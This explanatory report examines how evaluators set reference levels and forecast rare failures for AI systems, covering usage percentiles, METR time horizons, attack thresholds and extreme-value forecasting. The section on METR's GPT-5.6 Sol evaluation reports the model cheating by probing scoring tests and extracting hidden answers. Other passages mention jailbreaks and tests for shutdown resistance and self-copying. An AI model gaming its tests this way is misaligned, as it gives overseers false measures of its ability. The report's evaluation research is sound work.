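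It also weakened their predictions. They trained a simple statistical model to predict, from a task's ratings, whether a given AI model would succeed. They measured how often this predictor ranked a task the AI model passed above one the AI model failed, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictor scored 0.84 on the kinds of task it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. Two competing methods did worse on new tasks and new benchmarks. A company's own workload probably resembles a new benchmark, so evaluators should expect a score closer to 0.75.

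### How long agents work without stopping

Anthropic can observe a high percentile of real use directly in Claude Code, its programming agent. It measured the length of each turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable.

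The longest turns, which probably include many of the most ambitious jobs, nearly doubled in length in about three months, but an evaluator who followed the median would have seen hardly any change.

Turn length is still a poor measure of difficulty. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and a user can interrupt a hard job after ten seconds, which ends the turn. Anthropic compares its 99.9th percentile, by then about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. It warns that the two figures measure different things, since METR's is the time a person would need. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how far the model's ability exceeds what users ask of it, though Anthropic takes the evidence as a whole to mean that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

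The data also leave out some rare uses, and this gap matters more for safety. To protect privacy, Anthropic groups similar actions on its public interface and automatically excludes groups with too few customers or too few actions. A dangerous job that only one customer runs would not appear. Some of the riskiest groups that do appear may be security tests rather than real work, and Anthropic often cannot tell which. An evaluator who used these records would understand ordinary use much better than rare cases.

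### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

Car regulators have already combined a range of real situations with a standard of performance. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which keep a car in its lane without the driver's intervention. It entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The regulation requires that the system not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The word "foreseeable" limits which situations the manufacturer must consider, and "preventable" sets how well the car must handle them.

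The standard for "preventable" is a simulated competent and careful human driver. The text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, describes two versions of this driver, the first of which only brakes. When another car cuts in, this driver perceives a risk once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of 0.774g. At 60 km/h, the driver's car travels about 19 metres in the 1.15 seconds before it starts to slow.

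The second driver anticipates a collision and brakes in proportion to the risk, starting gently and going up to 6 metres per second squared. If the simulated driver would crash anyway, the cut-in counts as unpreventable. UNECE expects automated systems to avoid some of these collisions too.

An evaluator could borrow this idea for AI by asking which refunds a careful clerk would get right. That would give a reason for the pass mark, which a percentile alone does not provide. But it would excuse the model for any mistake the clerk would have made, however much it cost.

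De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, point out that the regulation does not define "reasonably foreseeable" numerically. Researchers have tried to derive a number from traffic data. Nakamura, Muslim and colleagues (2022), in *Defining Reasonably Foreseeable Parameter Ranges Using Real-World Traffic Data*, fit a statistical distribution to the measurements that describe a manoeuvre and keep a range that contains, for example, 99% of the probability. In data on 1,000 cut-ins, only about ten would lie outside such a range on any one measurement, so the edge of the range would depend on a few unusual drivers and on the shape of the fitted curve.

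De Gelder and Op den Camp instead set a limit per hour of driving:

(expected cut-ins per hour) × (probability that a cut-in is outside the range) = accepted rate per hour

Suppose a car meets two cut-ins an hour. A range that contains 99% of them leaves out one every 50 hours, so a commuter could easily meet one within two months. If the regulator accepts one every 10,000 hours, the range has to contain 99.995% of cut-ins. On a quiet road with one cut-in every ten hours, 99.9% would be enough. Untested cases can therefore occur at very different rates under the same percentile. A percentile for an AI system has the same weakness unless the evaluator states how many jobs the system will do.

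The range also depends on where the data come from. *Comparison of Japanese and German data* (2022) analysed cut-ins from both countries because researchers expected traffic to differ between them, and international rules would have to account for such differences. A furniture shop would likewise be unwise to use a T-shirt shop's 99th percentile.

### A percentile by count and a percentile by harm

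Every percentile so far counts tasks, and gives a mistaken refund of 20 dollars the same weight as a mistake that bankrupts the shop. Suppose a system will do 10,000 tasks, and that the harder ones also have more at stake:

| Number of tasks | Possible loss on each | Total possible loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,900 | $100 | $990,000 | 1.9% |
| 99 | $10,000 | $990,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 | $50 million | $50 million | 96.2% |

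A reference level at the 99th percentile covers 99% of the tasks but only about 2% of the possible loss. The 99.99th percentile covers all but one task, but still only 3.8% of the loss. Setting the level by a percentile of harm would instead mean ordering the tasks by possible loss and adding them until they covered 99% of the total loss, which in this example would require including the one remaining task.

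However, evaluators have to know about that task. If they sample 1,000 of the 10,000 tasks at random, they have a 90% chance of missing it. If they miss it, they would estimate the average possible loss at around $200 a task, when the true average is $5,198. If the sample includes it, they would estimate about $50,000. Neither estimate is close to the true average, so evaluators would need to look for high-stakes tasks deliberately, for example by asking which accounts the system can empty and which records it can delete.

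The task that can do the most damage may not be difficult. An agent can delete a customer database with one short command, which would rank near the bottom of a list sorted by difficulty. A model that passes at the 99th percentile of difficulty has shown it can handle harder work than this, but it might still run the command at the wrong moment once in 10,000 opportunities. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions among fewer than a million. The percentage also does not distinguish an email to the wrong customer from something much worse.

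### When users bring harder work

A percentile of real tasks describes past use, but people give models harder tasks as the models improve. Usage records are also biased towards tasks that earlier models could do, because users rarely keep giving a model a task it always fails. A company that sets its reference level from last year's tasks could approve a new model for work that nobody had tried when the company collected the data.

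Use can change even without a new model. Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which Anthropic took as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users also became more trusting with experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. An evaluator who updated the reference level only when a new model came out would miss these changes.

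The obvious reply is to measure again at regular intervals. Anthropic said it planned to extend its analysis over time, and a later Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026. JAMA, the Japanese carmakers' trade association, has also updated its guidelines for testing automated vehicles. Its *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2025) is the fourth version of a document first published in October 2020. By the third version, in December 2022, the guidelines covered ordinary roads as well as limited-access highways.

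New measurements can still mislead evaluators who look only at the percentile. After mid-January 2026, Claude Code's longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggested that one reason was new users, since the user base doubled between January and mid-February. Suppose a system does a million jobs a month, 1,000 of which would take a person more than a day. If new users add a million easy jobs, the share of these long jobs falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the 99.9th percentile of job length drops. A company that then lowered its reference level would be testing less demanding work, even though its model still received 1,000 of the long jobs a month. It should track the number of hard jobs as well as their share.

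A developer can also give the new model to a limited group of users and set the level from what they ask it to do. Unlike records from the old model, this shows how people use the new one. Jones and colleagues think data from such a beta test can partly correct for differences between test inputs and real ones, but not for changes over time. The trial also has to be large, because 1,000 jobs would include only about one above the 99.9th percentile. People who volunteer for an early release may also be more skilled or more cautious than later customers.

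## Reading a model's capability level from its success rate

A developer has no usage records for a model it has not released, and records from older models go out of date. Evaluators can instead test the model itself on tasks that range from trivial to very hard and record how its success rate falls as the tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the highest difficulty at which it still achieves a success rate the evaluators have chosen.

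A model's measured capability level depends heavily on the chosen success rate. In one set of tests, the same model's level was nearly five hours at a 50% success rate and under half an hour at 80%.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, that METR used in its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it with a success rate of 50%.

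To measure how long a task takes people, METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. It uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would finish sooner.

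The model then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, with software that lets it run code and use other tools. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR gives less weight to tasks that belong to a family of similar tasks. In a family of 16, each task gets a quarter of the usual weight, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates success to the logarithm of task length. The formula that METR gives in an analysis of its modelling choices simplifies to

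P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of one hour. If β is 0.5, which makes the curve flatter, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

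A 50% success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time it examined the model's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

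If a model cannot do a task, an attacker gains nothing by trying a hundred times. But eight failures in a row don't prove that the model cannot do it, so one of a hundred attempts might still succeed.

### A low rate for attacks and a high rate for jobs

Irregular, an AI security company, suggests reading the capability level at a much lower success rate. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method in which evaluators sort tasks into difficulty levels and calculate the model's success rate at each. The capability level is the difficulty level at which the success rate falls to a threshold the evaluators chose in advance, such as 10%. Suppose a model solves 95% of tasks at level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3, 10% at level 4 and 1% at level 5. A 50% threshold puts the model at level 3, and a 10% threshold puts it at level 4.

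A low success rate is the right threshold for judging capability when one success in many tries is enough to cause the harm, as when an attacker breaks into a hospital's network on the tenth attempt.

The number of tries an attacker gets should determine the required success rate. If each try is independent and succeeds with probability p, an attacker with n tries has an even chance of success when 1 − (1 − p)^n equals one half. For ten tries, p is about 6.7%, and for a hundred it is about 0.7%. Irregular's example of 10% corresponds to six or seven tries, so it would be too high for an attacker who can run a model all night at little cost. If the first failed attempt alerted the hospital, 10% would be too low.

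A high success threshold is appropriate when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. If the online shop's agent handles 80% of a certain kind of refund correctly, it has only about a 1% chance of getting 20 in a row right. To have a 95% chance, it would need a success rate of about 99.7% on each refund. The shop could accept a lower rate if its staff could easily spot and correct mistakes. A METR note by one of the time-horizon paper's main authors makes a similar point about delegation, that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more because reliability is critical and people cannot easily verify the result.

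Evaluators have to combine a model's capability levels on single skills into a judgement about harm. In Irregular's method, an attack can usually succeed through several combinations of skills, each with its own minimum levels, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in any one combination. A model that can only write convincing phishing emails could not attack a large company's network by itself. The risk would be much higher if it could also exploit basic software flaws and move from one machine to another.

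Reading a model's capability level for every skill at a 10% success rate can overstate this danger. If an attack has three steps and the model manages each one 10% of the time, it completes the whole attack in one run out of 1,000. But if the attacker can retry each step separately, a 10% success rate may be enough.

METR's 50% rate fits neither case. Kwa and colleagues chose it because it is the easiest rate to estimate well. Using it was cautious in the forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because the two dangers METR considered would require a very reliable model, and a model's horizon is shorter at high reliability than at 50%. Using it would be incautious for an attack that has to work only once.

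### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The METR author said he had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The upper end of the interval is just above 20 hours, the level METR had judged still too low for the two dangers in its forecast.

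METR put the model's horizon at 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. Someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised might want its horizon at 99%. METR has not published that figure, and any estimate would depend on the shape of the curve.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve than METR's. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material:

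P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

In Ord's model, the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long. METR's curve has two parameters, so it can fit both published figures for Opus 4.5, which gives a β of about 0.58.

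| Success rate | Ord's model, from the 50% figure alone | Logistic curve through both figures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 hours | 206 hours |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 99% | about 4 minutes | about 7 seconds |

This is an illustration, not a measurement of Opus 4.5 at 10% or 99%. The two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ by a factor of more than 30 at 99%, so the level at 99% depends almost entirely on which curve the evaluator assumes.

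The same problem affects the low success rates that matter for attacks. At a 10% success rate, the logistic curve gives 206 hours, but even METR's newer and longer set of tasks contains no task over 30 hours. Evaluators who want to read a model's level at 10% need tasks hard enough that the model fails nine times in ten.

Even with the same type of curve, the estimated 99% horizon for the same model can change with the task set. On METR's newer set of tasks, Opus 4.5 has nearly the same 50% horizon, about 4.9 hours, but its 80% horizon is about 49 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists values from METR's data file. A logistic curve through those two figures gives about 46 seconds at 99%, more than six times the earlier result.

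Ord found that the constant failure rate fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic curve, though he did not use a formal statistical test. His best example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. His model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. The fit is much worse for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, where the predicted 80% horizon of 93 minutes is more than three times the measured value.

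One reason for the gap may be that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for a model. Ord explains that if people of different abilities each have a constant failure rate, their combined success rate falls more slowly than his formula predicts. Combining tasks of different difficulty has the same effect. If some two-hour tasks are easy for a model and others are nearly impossible, its overall curve can be flat even if its failure rate on each kind is constant. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours were split roughly this way.

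Ord noticed that the success rate of the people METR hired also fell more slowly than his model predicts as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at recovering from their mistakes, or the group may have mixed strong and weak performers.

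The choice of curve also affects how soon a model could become reliable at work that today's models complete only half the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR (2026) later measured a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. At that rate, the delay would be about 2.2 years on Ord's curve, but about 4.1 years on the logistic curve through the original figures for Opus 4.5.

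### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

According to the METR author's note, estimating a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task lengths. The rule of three gives a similar number, since 300 tasks without a failure put the failure rate below 1% with about 95% confidence. If each band covered one doubling in length, the range from one second to 16 hours would have about 16 bands and require about 4,800 tasks, while METR's newer set has about 230.

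The tasks would also have to vary as much as real work does. Otherwise the set might omit kinds of tasks that the model fails in actual use, and the 99% figure would be too high even with thousands of tasks.

Mistakes in the tests also make a 99% horizon hard to measure. If the scoring program rejected correct answers on 2% of tasks, a perfect model would score 98% at every task length, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The METR author says the error rate would have to be far below 1%. A 2% error rate makes little difference to a 50% horizon.

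Even the 80% horizon is less informative than it looks, because METR calculates it from the same two parameters as the 50% horizon. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even though it has not got worse at any task. The author calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

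The 50% and 80% horizons can still lead to different decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, twice the 5.9 hours of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but their 80% horizons are almost equal, at 70 and 66 minutes. A company choosing between them for unsupervised work would have little reason to prefer Opus 4.6, while an evaluator worried about a single lucky success would treat it as considerably more capable.

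### A fixed rate or a human one

People fail at long tasks too. The people METR hired had a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes, so by this measure GPT-5 had already surpassed them. Some critics therefore argue that evaluators should compare a model with people at each task length, and define its level as the length up to which it is more reliable than people.

These critics point out that METR's fitted curve for people gives a success rate of about 3% on tasks that last a month, so they see no reason to call a model less than human for succeeding on fewer than half of such tasks. The 3% figure counts every hour of the month. For a month of 167 working hours, the curve gives about 7%, which does not weaken the argument much.

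GPT-5 does better than METR's hired group on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and the two curves cross at about four and a half hours. By this measure, the best models' level was doubling every 1.9 months before Opus 4.5, while METR's 50% horizon was doubling every seven months over the same period.

For Opus 4.5, the calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. Its curve was almost parallel to the human one, so the two crossed extremely far out, at a point that meant very little. The critics accept that nobody should take the number literally. When they assumed that people succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% that METR's fitted curve gives, the level for Opus 4.5 dropped to 36 minutes.

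That sensitivity is the best reason to keep a fixed rate for now. METR doubts that its hired professionals had strong enough incentives to finish the hardest tasks, and says many of their failures were unrelated to the difficulty of the work. A fixed rate does not depend on how often they gave up, but it still depends on how fast they worked, because METR sets task lengths using only the times of their successful attempts. If it also treated someone who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than six hours, its task lengths would increase.

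With better data on people, the choice between a human comparison and a fixed success rate would depend on the claim. A threshold such as Anthropic's, which is based on whether models could replace its researchers, calls for a comparison with researchers. For an agent that could delete a customer database, a fixed rate is more useful, because the customers lose their records whether or not a person would have made the same mistake. UN Regulation No. 157 uses a human standard for a dangerous activity, but that standard is a competent and careful driver, and the people METR hired do not meet that description on the longest tasks.

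### How the analysis changes the level

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The old method included a penalty that favoured flatter curves. Strong models succeed on most of METR's tasks, so their 50% point lies near the end of the available data, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally increased the 80% horizons.

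The corrected method can still give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, though its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks. When a model fails one, the fitted curve flattens to accommodate the failure, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. A careless slip on a five-minute task can therefore make a model appear more capable of a 12-hour one. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable alternative curves that METR tried, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of two.

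METR tested these curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. A logistic curve with the same β for every model predicted best. If that is the right curve, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and the apparent differences in reliability between models are mostly noise. The ordinary logistic curve predicted the hidden results about as well as a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate fall as a task goes on, but the two can still disagree at the high reliability that matters. For example, a Weibull curve through the two original figures for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about 2.5 seconds instead of seven.

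A few tasks can affect the result even more than the curve does. Leaving out METR's public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a small group of AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Training on the public tasks could have caused this improvement, but Anthropic told METR that the model had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that it had memorised them.

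The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The newer set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them when it released the set in January 2026. Some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Noise in the task lengths also tends to make 80% horizons too short.

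METR tried to estimate the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to a data set with no noise. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 38 minutes. Without the public tasks, it fell to 5 hours 20 minutes. Defensible choices can therefore more than halve the headline figure, although METR warned readers not to rely on these particular numbers. The lower estimate is close to the bottom of the model's 95% interval, which runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

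An evaluator arguing that a model is too weak to cause harm should therefore use the upper end of the interval, and one arguing that people can rely on it should use the lower end. For Opus 4.6, an evaluator arguing that the model is too weak to cause harm would have to assume a horizon of 60 hours, twice the length of the longest task in the set.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed a larger problem, cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

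METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

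METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A month earlier, when it added Claude Mythos Preview to its published results, it had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

How evaluators should score cheating depends on the claim they want to support. Someone who wants to delegate work should count it as failure, because a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to a customer. In an argument that a model lacks a capability, counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. If the concern is cyberattacks, getting around a computer system's rules may be the skill evaluators want to measure.

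METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the success curve. OpenAI had to review and approve the text before METR could publish it, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

By September, METR was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research, including a test of conceptual reasoning and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible (METR, 2026). Five tasks can show whether a model has a particular skill, but they are too few to fit a curve across the whole range of difficulty.

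*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader update that METR released on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement than on programming.

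In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful. A task that every model fails sets an upper limit on what the models can do, but it doesn't show how close any of them is to succeeding.

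## Forecasting the worst failures from a small test

Every method so far chooses one task or difficulty level to represent the rest. Evaluators can instead try to estimate the rare, extreme failures directly. They measure how close a system comes to failing on each input in a small test, work out how the smallest margin shrinks as the number of inputs grows, and extend that trend to the number of inputs expected in deployment.

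Engineers plan flood defences in a similar way. Fifty years of river records probably contain no thousand-year flood, but hydrologists can estimate how high one would be by fitting a curve to the highest recorded levels. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and extrapolates beyond them.

Counting only failures discards much of the information in a test. If a model passes every test, the rule of three gives the same bound on the failure rate whether the model never came close to failing or almost failed twenty times. A forecast based on near misses can reflect this difference, and it estimates the risk for a deployment of a stated size. Evaluators then have to argue that the trend continues beyond their data and that the test contains the same kinds of input as real use, instead of arguing that a particular task is at least as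 hard as anything in the job.

### From near misses to a forecast

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a forecast of this kind for language models. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability distinguishes a query that elicits the behaviour once in a million attempts from one that elicits it once in a hundred, even if the model refused both when each was tried once.

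Evaluators first estimate p for every query in the test. They then turn each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A higher p gives a higher score. Next, they rank the queries and keep the ten with the highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. The share of queries that score above a given level is the survival, S. Evaluators fit a straight line to the ten points:

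log S = a × score + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Among n deployment queries, the highest score should be close to the level that one query in n exceeds, so evaluators set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability.

Suppose the online shop worries that its agent will pay a refund on an order that never existed. In a test of 1,000 requests, the one-in-100 request has a p of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 request has a p of one in 10,000. As requests get ten times rarer, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the scores lie on a straight line, it falls by another third with every further tenfold step:

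| How rare the request is | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| One in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| One in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| One in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| One in a million | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If the shop had run each of its 1,000 test requests once, it would almost certainly have seen no false refunds. But the forecast implies that the worst of 100,000 requests would trigger a false refund about once in every 60 attempts.

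The example also shows why the score takes the logarithm twice. Between the one-in-100 and the one-in-1,000 request, p rises a hundredfold. If a straight line through log p continued at that rate, p would reach 100% at one in 100,000 and an impossible 10,000% at one in a million. With the second logarithm, p approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, and for one of them, the Gumbel, log S is nearly linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type because drawing more queries and keeping the worst is a little like training a model for longer, and in training, the logarithm of a model's error has fallen steadily as the logarithm of computing power has risen. This analogy cannot establish that a particular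 model's scores will stay on the line, so the case for the method depends mostly on how accurate its forecasts were.

### Three ways to state the risk

Worst-query risk is the highest p among the deployment queries. For the shop, it is 1.7% over 100,000 requests. This figure matters most if somebody can find the worst request and send it repeatedly. A fraudster who sent it 100 times would have about an 81% chance of getting at least one false refund.

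Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold. At a 50% threshold, the shop's line gives a frequency of about one request in 2.4 billion. This measure suits failures that become serious when a query causes them routinely. For example, someone could publish a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) for others to use.

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It combines every query's p using the formula for at least one failure. If the shop's line held throughout, the aggregate risk would be about 12% for 100,000 requests and about 74% for a million, even though the worst of the million requests would trigger a false refund only 6.5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that aggregate risk could be high when no query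 reliably produced the behaviour. A developer who searched only for reliable jailbreaks would miss this risk.

None of the three measures includes the cost of a failure.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues' main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. In most of the experiments, the researchers chose one sentence containing the information and calculated the exact probability that the model under test would write it, instead of sampling answers. This method is fast and precise, but it understates the danger because a model can reveal the same information in many other ways.

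The researchers then split the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Accuracy was lower across a wider range of tests (100 to 1,000 queries) and deployments (10,000 to 90,000 queries), where 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten.

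The average error over that range was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably concerned tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with tests of 100 queries to about 1.3 with tests of 1,000.

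For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size, because a forecast that is too low gives the developer false confidence. The straight-line method's forecasts of worst-query risk were too low 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which uses the average and spread of all the scores instead of the ten highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, and by larger amounts. Typical queries evidently predicted the extreme ones poorly. The gap between the methods was wider for behaviour frequency, where the straight-line method was wrong by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average and the log-normal fit by more than three.

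In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a key piece of information. In some cases, no test query produced that information more than half the time, but at least one deployment query did. The forecast correctly put the worst deployment query above 50% in 75% of these cases, so a developer would have had no such warning in the rest.

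The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model a role such as health or sales assistant. They tested the model under each prompt with multiple-choice questions about gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers combined sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools.

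The longest forecasts covered deployments about a thousand times larger than the test. A developer who tests 1,000 queries and expects a billion would need a forecast for a deployment a million times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think this needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale, but their errors tended to grow with distance, and a line through ten points is sensitive to each of them. In the shop's case, suppose the one-in-1,000 request had a p of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000. That tenfold change in one input would lower the forecast for 100,000 requests about fiftyfold, from 1.7% to 0.03%.

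The researchers point out that evaluators could instead search for the worst inputs directly. But a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, and it may miss others because it covers the wrong inputs. Forecasts can still help direct a search. In a test of whether to generate attacks with a cheap model or an expensive one, the forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. It was right 79% of the time when the options differed by more than a factor of 100.

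### Measuring probabilities too small to observe

To make a forecast, evaluators need good estimates of p for the ten highest-scoring queries. If p is one in a million, they would have to sample millions of answers to measure it by counting. They can avoid this sampling by calculating the probability that the model produces one fixed sentence, but that leaves out other harmful answers.

Importance sampling is a more general solution. Evaluators sample from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweight the results to correct for the change. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced the problem of estimating rare-event probabilities for language models, under the name low probability estimation. The paper studied rare inputs by estimating how often a random input makes a model produce one particular token (a word or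 part of one) when the model always picks its most likely next token.

The researchers used very small models, with one to four layers, and tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, and they checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. Importance sampling did best. It searched for inputs that made the token likely and weighted each one by how often it would have come up by chance.

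The method depends on finding at least one such input. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code computed from its input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers. A model that misbehaves only after a secret phrase could make the search fail for the same reason. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In their tests, this did worse than importance sampling but better than random sampling.

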